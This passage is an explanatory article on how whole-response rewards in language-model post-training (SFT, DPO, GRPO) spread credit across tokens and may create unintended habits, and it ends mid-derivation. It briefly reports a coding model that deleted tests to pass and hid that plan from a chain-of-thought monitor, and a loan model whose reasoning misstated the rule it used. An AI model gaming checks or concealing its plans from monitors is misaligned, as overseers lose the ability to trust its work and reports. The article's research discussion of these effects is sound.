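# How rewarding whole responses gives language models unintended habits

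## How one judgement on a whole response trains a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoner that works through mathematics and code before answering. Models also come out of post-training with unintended habits, such as stock phrases, padding, flattery and garbled reasoning. Researchers disagree about where these habits come from, and much of the disagreement is about the fact that most post-training methods judge a response as a whole and then adjust the probability of every piece of text in it.

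Post-training greatly changes how a model responds. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models' responses to the same prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, gives the name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

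### Tokens, prefixes and the policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes the prompt and all the tokens written so far, together called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the model is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token.

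Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

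This sum is how a judgement on a whole response affects each token. To make a response more likely, training has to make tokens in it more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning method GRPO, puts the main kinds of post-training into one template. Leaving aside a division by the length of the response, each of them changes the parameters in the direction

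$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ makes token $y_t$ more likely after its prefix. The coefficient $c_t$ sets how far they move, and a negative coefficient makes the token less likely. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they set $c_t$.

Tokens with the same coefficient do not all move by the same amount. The network gives each token a raw score before turning the scores into probabilities, and the gradient with respect to a token's own raw score is one minus the token's probability. With the same coefficient, a token at probability 0.1 gets a push ninety times as strong as a token at 0.99. All prefixes share the same parameters, so a push on one phrase in one response also changes the odds of that phrase in other conversations. This is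 how an accident in one response could become a general habit.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest kind of post-training is imitation. Developers collect prompts with responses worth copying, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative log-probability of the example, summed over its tokens:

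$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Developers mask out the prompt, so the sum covers only the response and the model does not learn to imitate users. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples for this stage, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

Lambert calls SFT a "per-token update", in contrast to methods that work on the level of the response. In one sense this is right, because every position has its own target. If the model would have put the wrong word at position 40, the loss corrects it there. But the example itself is chosen as a whole. A person or a filter decides that the text deserves imitation, and every token in it then gets $c_t = 1$. *DeepSeekMath* describes the reward in SFT as "human selection" for this reason. A needless closing offer of further help counts for as much as the fact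 that the user wanted. The loss also contains no bad examples, and no token in the dataset gets a negative coefficient, though raising one token's probability lowers those of its competitors.

The selection can also be automatic. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each problem, a program keeps those with the correct final answer, and developers fine-tune on what remains. The coefficient is then 1 for every token of a correct response and 0 for every token of an incorrect one. So even fine-tuning, which looks like the most fine-grained method, can depend on judgements of whole responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of filtering to build most of a dataset of about 800,000 examples for its reasoning model R1.

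### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference training uses such comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks one, and developers then commonly train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The usual version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

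$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. The reward model is typically a language model with one small added layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. The training data record which response was chosen, but not which sentence led to the choice.

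Developers can then use the reward model in reinforcement learning, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the known solution to the penalised problem, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

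$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Write $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value in the reference model. What remains is then a loss on the policy itself, known as DPO:

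$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability compared with the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference model. A gradient step raises the log-probability of the whole preferred text and lowers that of the whole rejected text, using one weight, $w$, for the pair. This weight is large when the policy ranks the two the wrong way round. In the template above, every token of the preferred response gets the coefficient $+\beta w$ and every token of the rejected response gets $-\beta w$. The preference covers two complete texts and doesn't identify which sentence decided the rater's choice.

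*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response were responsible for its reward. It classes DPO as giving implicit credit to single tokens. After training, one can read the ratio of the policy's probability for each token to the reference model's as an estimate of that token's value. This may well be a useful way to extract information from a trained model, but it adds no information to the preference label, so any token-level credit has to come from how the network generalises across many pairs.

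### The policy gradient, baselines and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses. It writes a response $y$, called a rollout, to a prompt $x$, and a reward model or an automatic check gives the rollout a reward $R(x,y)$. Training is on-policy when the current version of the model writes the rollouts. The SFT examples above mostly come from other sources, and standard DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training.

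The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over all the responses the policy might write. To find the direction of improvement, differentiate that average and use the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

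In the policy gradient, the reward is outside the sum over tokens, so the same number multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability in the response.

Used as it stands, the formula is very noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training pushes up every response that earns anything, and pushes the good ones up harder. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward for that prompt. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one:

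$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The difference $R - b$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. Training now makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets a separate advantage for each token. It trains another large network, the value function, to predict from each prefix how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network for two reasons. It takes about as much memory as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward model usually scores only the last one. The replacement was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group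 of $G$ responses, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward measured against the group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of response } i$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose a model writes four responses to a mathematics problem, one correct with reward 1 and three wrong with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of the correct response then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token of the wrong ones gets about −0.58. If the correct response happens to open by complimenting the user on the question, the tokens in the compliment also get about +1.73.

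When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

In practice, GRPO does not treat every token exactly alike. The penalty for drifting from the reference model differs from token to token. When developers take several steps on the same batch, a clipping rule also removes the gradient for tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. Both effects depend on how the policy has moved. "Uniform credit", however, refers to the part of the update that carries the reward, which is the same for every token.

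The derivation above contains no approximation. Averaged over every response the policy could write, a single multiplier for the whole response gives exactly the direction that increases expected reward. A real training step is noisy because it uses only a handful of those responses. (GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation and by response length are practical additions that depart from the pure formula.) In practice, GRPO with 64 responses per question raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

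### How many tokens share one reward

The number of tokens behind each judgement has grown quickly. Zhang estimates that a response takes about 500 tokens for a GSM8K-level problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Agents, which are models that use tools over many turns, can take even more. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A check that returns only "passed" or "failed" gives at most one bit of information about all the tokens in a run.

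Most of those tokens probably did not matter to the result. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a small set of tokens decides whether an answer is correct and that many of the others are largely syntactic. To test whether a token is decisive, they replace it with the model's second most likely token, let the model finish by always taking the most likely token, and check whether a correct answer becomes wrong. GRPO gives decisive tokens and the rest the same advantage. Zhang considers this tolerable for reasoning within a single response, where the noise stays manageable, but much worse for agents, where one wrong tool call at the third turn brings the same penalty on dozens of sound actions after it.

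### What counts as an artifact

From here on, "artifact" means a habit that post-training produced, that the developers did not intend, and that does not serve the purpose of the reward. One example is the repeated mention of goblins in answers from OpenAI's models. A change of style alone is not enough to count as an artifact. Lambert describes style and format as the main things preference training is meant to change, so a bulleted answer may be what the developers wanted, though bullets in a letter of condolence would be harder to defend. Some cases remain arguable because developers rarely write down the purpose of a reward in enough detail to settle them.

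The text the judge scores, the tokens the update changes and the quality the score measures are separate things, but arguments about artifacts often mix them up. In a typical mathematics run, a program checks only the final answer, the update changes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it, and the score measures correctness, not the quality of the prose. In preference training, the reward model reads the prompt and the response together, but the update covers only the response. The score measures whatever raters tended to choose, which can include length itself, a bias Lambert lists among the method's known difficulties.

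Some reward models for reasoning, known as outcome reward models, estimate the probability of success at each token. Developers train all of a response's estimates towards the same label, which records whether the final answer was right, so a token's score isn't necessarily a measure of that token's own quality.

A flawed score and coarse credit assignment need different fixes. If raters like long answers and the reward model has learned that preference, perfect credit assignment would reward the padding precisely, and only a better score would help. If the score instead measures correctness without error, but the successful responses happened to contain a verbal tic, a better measure of correctness wouldn't remove the tic, though finer credit assignment might.

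Researchers disagree about what causes unintended habits. Some blame giving every part of a response the same credit, because training then reinforces everything in a rewarded response, including whatever was there by accident. Others argue that features unrelated to the reward appear in good and bad responses alike, so training encourages and discourages them by roughly equal amounts. A third view is that the reward or the set of examples already favoured the habit before any update took place.

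## The view that everything in a rewarded response is reinforced

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, argued against uniform credit in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, and three reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token of those three more likely, including any wrong steps the model took before reaching the answer. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields one number, which the update spreads over the whole attempt. A person who had solved the problem would go back and work out which parts went well. Karpathy still prefers reinforcement learning to the imitation that preceded it, because it lets a model discover solutions that no human has shown it.

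This view is correct about a single update on a successful response. It matters because successful responses contain a fair amount that is wrong or useless. *FAPO* (2025) used the model Qwen3-32B to check responses with correct final answers and found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. *RAGEN* (2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Over three turns, a model made incoherent plans, one of which involved "pushing the target", but the box still ended up in the right place. The reward applied to the plans as well as the moves. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) makes the general point that when only the final answer is rewarded, every route to that answer earns the same reward, including a guess followed by an invented justification.

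In *FAPO*, rewarding flawed successes helped the model improve early in training, when it could seldom solve a problem properly, but limited its progress later.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6, and one of the model's four responses is correct. As in the earlier GRPO example, every token of the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73. This response opens with filler, "Okay, here we go", then usefully splits the product into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6. Next, it mistakenly writes 7 × 6 = 48. It checks the total by adding 17 six times, notices the discrepancy and ends with 102.

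To keep the arithmetic short, treat each of the three parts as one choice between writing it and writing something else, with separate raw scores for each choice. Assume also that the three failed responses never faced these choices. If $p$ is the probability of the part before the update, $A$ the advantage and $\eta$ the size of the step, the update raises the raw score of the part by $\eta A (1-p)$ and lowers that of its alternative by the same amount. The new probability $p'$ therefore satisfies

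$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + 2\eta A(1-p)$$

The table shows the results with $\eta = 0.1$. The last column assumes a judge who can score each part separately, giving the useful step +1.73, the mistake −1.73 and the filler 0.

| Part of the response | Probability before | After uniform credit | After separate credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler phrase | 0.200 | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| Useful step | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
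| Mistake | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.036 |

Uniform credit makes all three more likely. The mistake's probability rises the most in proportion, by more than a third, while the useful step's rises by about a twentieth. The mistake was the least likely of the three, so it received the largest update.

### How an accident could become a habit

A single push of this size would soon be lost among thousands of others, but Caleb Biddulph's essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes how its effect might last. The essay is about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Biddulph argues that much of this text is vestigial, meaning that it accompanied reward at some point in training but doesn't help the model now.

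The main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a chat model with 7 billion parameters plays a loan officer. The model reads an application, writes its reasoning and recommends approval or rejection. It is rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, but it never sees this rule.

1. Early in training, some responses approve a Canadian by luck. The reasoning in one of them may praise the applicant's steady job and leave out nationality altogether.
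2. The reward makes the approval more likely, and with it the remarks about the job.
3. The remarks are now more common, so they turn up in more of the rewarded responses and gain again.
4. Meanwhile, the network learns to get from nationality to the right answer internally, without writing anything about it. The remarks now make no difference to the reward, so there is no pressure to drop them.

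Under GRPO, the last step amounts to a freeze, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every response is correct.

In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) compares the process to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and then wears them to every big game. A model might stumble and repeat a word after some good reasoning in a successful response. Training strengthens the reasoning and the stumble together, so the next time the model reasons that way, it stumbles again. 1a3orn suggests the garbled repetitions of OpenAI's o3 model as a possible case, though a researcher commenting on *The unintelligibility is ours* attributes most of them to later safety training.

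### Does the loan model need its reasoning?

Biddulph predicted that the trained loan model would give much the same answers if it had no chance to reason first, and Arditi tested this. When the model reasoned first, it followed the nationality rule 99.5% of the time. Arditi then forced each response to begin with the recommendation. Accuracy fell to 73.6% under the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning, and to 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give about 50%, so the network can apply most of the rule without writing out any reasoning. Biddulph attributes the remaining loss to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the error rate rose from one in 200 to roughly one in five.

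Arditi and colleagues had already run another test that fits the vestigial account less well. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning left out nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning in place and had the model choose again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so when the reasoning was present, the decision mostly followed it rather than the nationality in the prompt. This happened because the reasoning already favored a verdict. The model had called a shortfall of $1,090 a year a minor concern for one Canadian applicant, but a sign of financial strain for an American with the same finances. The reasoning gave a false account of the rule, but it still influenced the final recommendation. Together, the two tests suggest that the model can usually manage without its reasoning but relies on it when it is present, which is a weaker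 conclusion than Biddulph's.

Chance isn't needed to explain why the reasoning survived, either. Training gave a small separate reward for correct formatting, which included putting reasoning between the right tags, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Nationality came up in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% after. These mentions look more like text that training left unchanged than a chance phrase that spread.

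The same experiment gives better evidence of spreading. Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. For each rule, they measured how strongly using the relevant attribute in the reasoning correlated with a correct answer before training. Training tended to make such reasoning more common where the correlation was positive and rarer where it was negative. If the rule is to approve people with a positive net income, a model that brings up income will usually get the answer right. If the rule is to approve people with a *negative* net income, the natural remark about healthy finances leads to the wrong answer, and the model does better when something else in the application distracts it. The shifts were modest, but they matter because text can gain from a correct answer without causing it, as long as it accompanies correct answers more often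 than wrong ones. If that correlation is stable, a larger sample will not remove it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used 40 kinds of puzzle to test whether rewarded reasoning affects a model's answer. They cut off each chain of thought at every token, made the model answer at that point, and measured how much the probability of its final answer had yet to change. A score near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where the reasoning ended up unused and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better. But the score reliably rose on tasks where training raised accuracy by more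 than 50 points.

This is good evidence that rewarding a model for its answers leaves in place text that the task doesn't need. It is weaker evidence about where the text came from, because Yu and colleagues started with models that could already write out their reasoning when told to.

### Would a length penalty remove it?

In the comments on Biddulph's essay, one reader guesses that vestigial text and other unhelpful tokens would mostly disappear if developers penalised long reasoning, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on the kind of input it was trained on. Biddulph agrees that a length penalty would probably work, and adds that in the loan task the model would probably write no reasoning at all. But Biddulph advises against the penalty because it could teach a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

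Neither of them tested this, but the exchange narrows the claim. Useless text survives when it doesn't lower the reward, which it would under a length penalty. The penalty would most reduce padding and empty reasoning. It would do little about a habit that adds no length, such as always choosing one stock word where another of the same length would do.

Biddulph also uses the idea to explain a case in which the reward covered more than the outcome. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on by deleting the tests. When only the outcome counted, the model wrote briefly that it would delete the tests, and did so. When a monitor penalised any mention of the plan, the model wrote a long and apparently sincere attempt at the problem, then cheated anyway. Biddulph first thought the long text was either meant to fool the monitor or a kind of secret code. Biddulph's later,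 simpler explanation is that before training, a model would most naturally arrive at cheating by trying to solve the problem and giving up. The monitor kept the model from learning to skip the attempt and announce the plan at once, so the attempt still usually came before the rewarded cheating. Biddulph presents this as speculation, and nobody has checked it against the model's responses during training.

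### Positive-credit contamination

Some tokens in a successful response are sampling errors. Training software typically samples from the model's whole vocabulary, so it occasionally picks a token to which the model gave a very low probability. *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "positive-credit contamination" when such a token makes no sense in its context, but the response still reaches the right answer and the token gets the same positive advantage as the sound reasoning around it. In one example, a response to a geometry problem starts with a needless table, broken mathematical terms, a few words of Korean and the word "Daisy", then restates the problem and solves it. Its advantage was 2.65, the value GRPO assigns to the only correct response in a group of eight.

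Lou and colleagues found similar debris in rewarded responses from two other models, including unrelated help messages and broken pieces of templates. Labelling every token during training would cost too much, so their correction, called TACO, relies on a score that the software can compute from the model's own probabilities:

$$r_t = -\log p_t - H_t + \log \alpha$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token that the software picked, and $-\log p_t$ is its surprisal, which is large for unlikely tokens. $H_t$ is the entropy, or average surprisal, at that position. Lou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. A token is suspect if its score is positive, which happens when $p_t$ is below $0.01\,e^{-H_t}$. When one token is almost certain to come next, any token with a probability below 1% is suspect. When ten tokens are equally likely, the limit drops to 0.1%, because an unusual choice there may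 be worthwhile exploration.

TACO then multiplies the positive advantage of a suspect token by $1 - 0.9\,(1 - e^{-r_t})$. A token with a probability of 0.1%, at a position where the model was almost certain of another token, keeps 19% of its credit. Every token keeps at least 10%, and TACO doesn't change the penalties in failed responses. On average, it reduced the credit of about 1.9% of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage.

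For each of four models, this small change raised the average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by roughly two to three points over GRPO. On the smallest model, GRPO scored 28.8 and TACO 31.7. When Lou and colleagues instead reduced the credit of randomly chosen tokens as a control, at the same rate and by the same amount, the score was 27.0, so it matters which tokens lose credit. Removing all positive credit from the suspect tokens gave 29.1, which suggests that some of them were worth learning from. When Lou and colleagues doubled the length of training on two of the models, GRPO's accuracy on a competition benchmark levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

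They also built an artificial task in which every step has its own known reward. In every setting, training that gave each step its own reward beat training that spread the total reward over all the steps. The gap was widest with long sequences, few good actions and small groups. The steps are independent, so when the total is spread over all of them, the other steps' rewards only add noise to each step's signal.

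These experiments show that credit for implausible tokens harms learning, but Lou and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test whether the trained models had fewer odd habits. A score based on rarity also addresses only part of the problem. In the worked example above, the mistake had a probability of 5% and the filler phrase 20%, so TACO would have left both with full credit. It might stop a rare accident from becoming a habit, but it doesn't filter out a habit that is already common.

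### What the view predicts

If habits start as accidents in rewarded responses, their content should be arbitrary. A phrase can become a habit without appealing to raters or being necessary for the task, so there should often be no particular reason why a model prefers one word to similar ones. 1a3orn adds that this can be tested by deleting such words from the reasoning, which should hurt performance only slightly or not at all.

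Two training runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts and reward should also develop different habits, because they will sample different lucky responses. They may still share some habits, since a phrase the starting model already uses often has more chances to appear in a lucky response. But if many runs end up with the same unusual phrase, luck is a poor explanation.

This view's most distinctive prediction is that habits can grow even when the reward doesn't depend on them. For example, filler phrases can spread when the reward depends only on whether the final number is correct. They should spread most when success is rare, because a lucky response then gets a large advantage, and when responses are long, because each contains more incidental text. A remark in the technical report on Meta's coding model, *CWM* (2025), fits this. Gibberish usually lowered the reward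 and declined early in training, but it could increase later, especially in long software engineering tasks, when some responses containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

The main objection is that noise should average out. The filler phrase in the worked example became more likely because no failed response had used it. If all three failed responses had opened with the same phrase at the same probability, their advantages of −0.58 each would have cancelled the successful response's +1.73.

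## The view that comparing good and bad responses cancels incidental features

A phrase that has no bearing on success should appear as often in failed responses as in successful ones. In Karpathy's example, three of a hundred attempts at a problem succeed. Suppose 20% of the attempts open with a needless "Okay, here we go", whether or not they succeed. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of about +5.69 and each failure about −0.176. On average, the phrase opens 0.6 of the three successes, which push it up by 3.41 in total, and 19.4 of the 97 failures, which push it down by 3.41. The totals cancel because there are enough failures to offset the much stronger push from each success.

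Each model update sums the gradients from a whole batch of responses, so two tokens with the same advantage in one response can receive very different net updates. Critics of uniform credit often leave failed responses out of this sum. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, object that the phrase "Let me think" gets the same gradient update as a critical calculation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that GRPO can distinguish good responses from bad ones but can't identify which tokens within a response were good, which is true when each response is considered alone.

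### Why a neutral token gets no push on average

Take a single prefix $s$ and let $v$ stand for the token that comes next. Because the probabilities of all the possible next tokens sum to one, the identity that allows a baseline also holds at this one position:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\big] = 0$$

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, derives much of the theory of policy gradients from this identity. For example, suppose the model opens with the filler phrase with probability 0.2 and every response earns the same reward. One time in five, the model writes the phrase, and the update raises the phrase's raw score by 0.8 units. The other four times, it writes something else, and the update lowers that score by 0.2 units each time, so the changes add up to zero. In the earlier worked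 example, the mistake got the largest push because it was the least likely item, but the model would make it only once in twenty tries.

Rewards differ in practice, and OpenAI's *Extra Material* shows how to deal with that. Consider all the responses that reach $s$ and continue with $v$. They end in different ways and earn different rewards, but the gradient at this position is the same in all of them, because it depends only on $s$ and $v$. In the average, one can therefore replace the reward of the whole response with $Q(s,v)$, the expected reward after writing $v$ at $s$. Let $V(s)$ be the expected reward at $s$ before the model picks a token. It is the same for every $v$, so the identity above allows subtracting it, and the expected update at $s$ is proportional to

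$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,v) - V(s)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

The bracket is the advantage of a single token. GRPO never calculates it, but the average over enough responses points in the same direction as if it did. The expected push on a token's own raw score works out as $\pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,[Q(s,v) - V(s)]$, which is zero if writing the token leaves the expected reward where it was. It doesn't matter how many successful responses contain the token. (Its probability can still shift somewhat if better and worse alternatives at the same point gain and lose.)

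Incidental features would cancel on average even if training used only successful responses, all weighted equally. Successes with the filler phrase would make it more likely, and successes without it would make it less likely. Using failures as well, with a baseline, makes the cancellation more reliable. For a neutral token, it halves the variance of the update when half the responses succeed and cuts it to a tenth when nine in ten do, but it makes hardly any difference when success is rare.

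Since the model picks each token at random given the prefix, responses that branch at one point are in effect a small randomised experiment on that token. The measured effect includes the token's influence on what the model writes next. In the loan experiment, remarks about healthy finances lowered the expected reward when the rule favoured a negative net income. Comparing responses therefore cancels only text that doesn't affect the outcome, which excludes some text that looks irrelevant.

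The result also depends on how training is set up:

- The current model wrote the responses. The identity averages over the same probabilities that the gradient differentiates, so it fails if another model, or an older version, wrote the text. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) gives two reasons why the match is often inexact even in ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers update the model between generating responses and training on them, and the software for the two jobs differs slightly in its arithmetic.
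- There are many responses. The expected push on a neutral token is zero, but the push in any one batch usually isn't.
- The update has no clipping, which can drop the gradient of some tokens and keep that of the tokens that would have balanced them.
- The update doesn't divide by the length of each response, which gives a token more weight in a short response than in a long one.

GRPO, as first published, violates the last two conditions by design. The argument doesn't apply to imitating examples from another source, because that method has no bad examples to compare with the good ones.

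OpenAI explains that some terms in the update have zero mean but nonzero variance, so they only add noise, which takes many responses to average out. Its example is reward that an agent received before it took an action. A standard remedy is to credit each action only with the rewards that follow it. This does not help a language model whose only reward arrives at the end, because that reward follows every token.

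### Eight responses worked by hand

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one prompt, four of them open with a filler phrase, and four of the eight succeed. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The advantages sum to zero, so the total push on the phrase's raw score equals the number of successes that contain it minus the number of failures that contain it. There are 70 ways to place four phrases among eight responses, all equally likely if the phrase is unrelated to success.

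| Successes with the phrase | Failures with the phrase | Arrangements | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −4 |

The phrase splits evenly between successes and failures in 36 of the 70 arrangements, gains in 17 and loses in 17. A single group therefore pushes a neutral phrase up or down almost half the time, but over many groups the net push grows much more slowly than it does for a useful step. After 100 such groups, the net push on the phrase would typically be around 15 in either direction. A step that appeared in three of the successes and one of the failures each time would have gained 200.

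This weakens one step in Biddulph's account of vestigial reasoning. A remark that becomes more common by luck then appears in more of the rewarded responses, but also in more of the failed ones. Unless the remark affects the outcome, one increase in its frequency doesn't make the next change more likely to be an increase than a decrease.

When success is rare, a meaningless word is more likely to be pushed down than up, though the average push is still zero. If one response in eight succeeds and the word appears in only one response, it has a one in eight chance of a push of +2.65 and a seven in eight chance of −0.38. Lou and colleagues' example of "Daisy" in a geometry solution is a case of the large push. A search through successful responses will find many such cases but none of the small penalties that balance them.

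### Where responses share an opening

If all eight responses open with the same words, the cancellation is exact and needs no averaging. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) extends this to openings that only some responses share. Sullivan and Koller proved that GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a response. This model gives each shared stretch of text the average reward of the responses that contain it. The proof assumes that the loss weights all tokens equally, regardless of response length, and that developers make one update per batch.

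In one example, three of six responses share an opening, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Their average, 0.33, is below the group's average of 0.42, so the shared opening has an advantage of −0.22. GRPO makes the opening less likely, even though the best response in the group begins with it.

Overlap of this kind is common. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses. That count is a poor measure of how much of the text benefits, because it includes groups where the only overlap is a single shared first token. But the proportion of tokens in shared stretches rose steeply as the model's accuracy levelled off.

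The comparison can also remove something useful. Sullivan and Koller had the small model GPT-2 choose a path through a branching tree. The best path shared its first turn with paths that carried a penalty. In one setting, models trained with GRPO found the best path early in training but never took it in the last 50 training steps. When Sullivan and Koller divided the training signal for each shared stretch by the number of responses that shared it, the models took the best path about 75% of the time.

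### Tokens that move against their own response

Once two responses diverge, their prefixes differ, so any cancellation between them has to come from how the network generalises. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. "Critic-free" methods, such as GRPO, work without a value network. They trained three models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding only the correct answer, and recorded the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after single training steps.

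Training moved the probabilities of nearly half of the tokens in the opposite direction to their response's advantage, making many tokens in correct responses less likely and many in wrong responses more likely. Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. The proportions of rising and falling tokens were almost the same in correct and wrong responses, as were the sizes of the changes. Token flipping became much rarer when they removed the failed responses from the update.

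To explain it, they worked out how a small step changes one token. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $j$, $A_j$ the advantage of the response it belongs to, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch and $\eta$ the size of the step. Then, to a first approximation,

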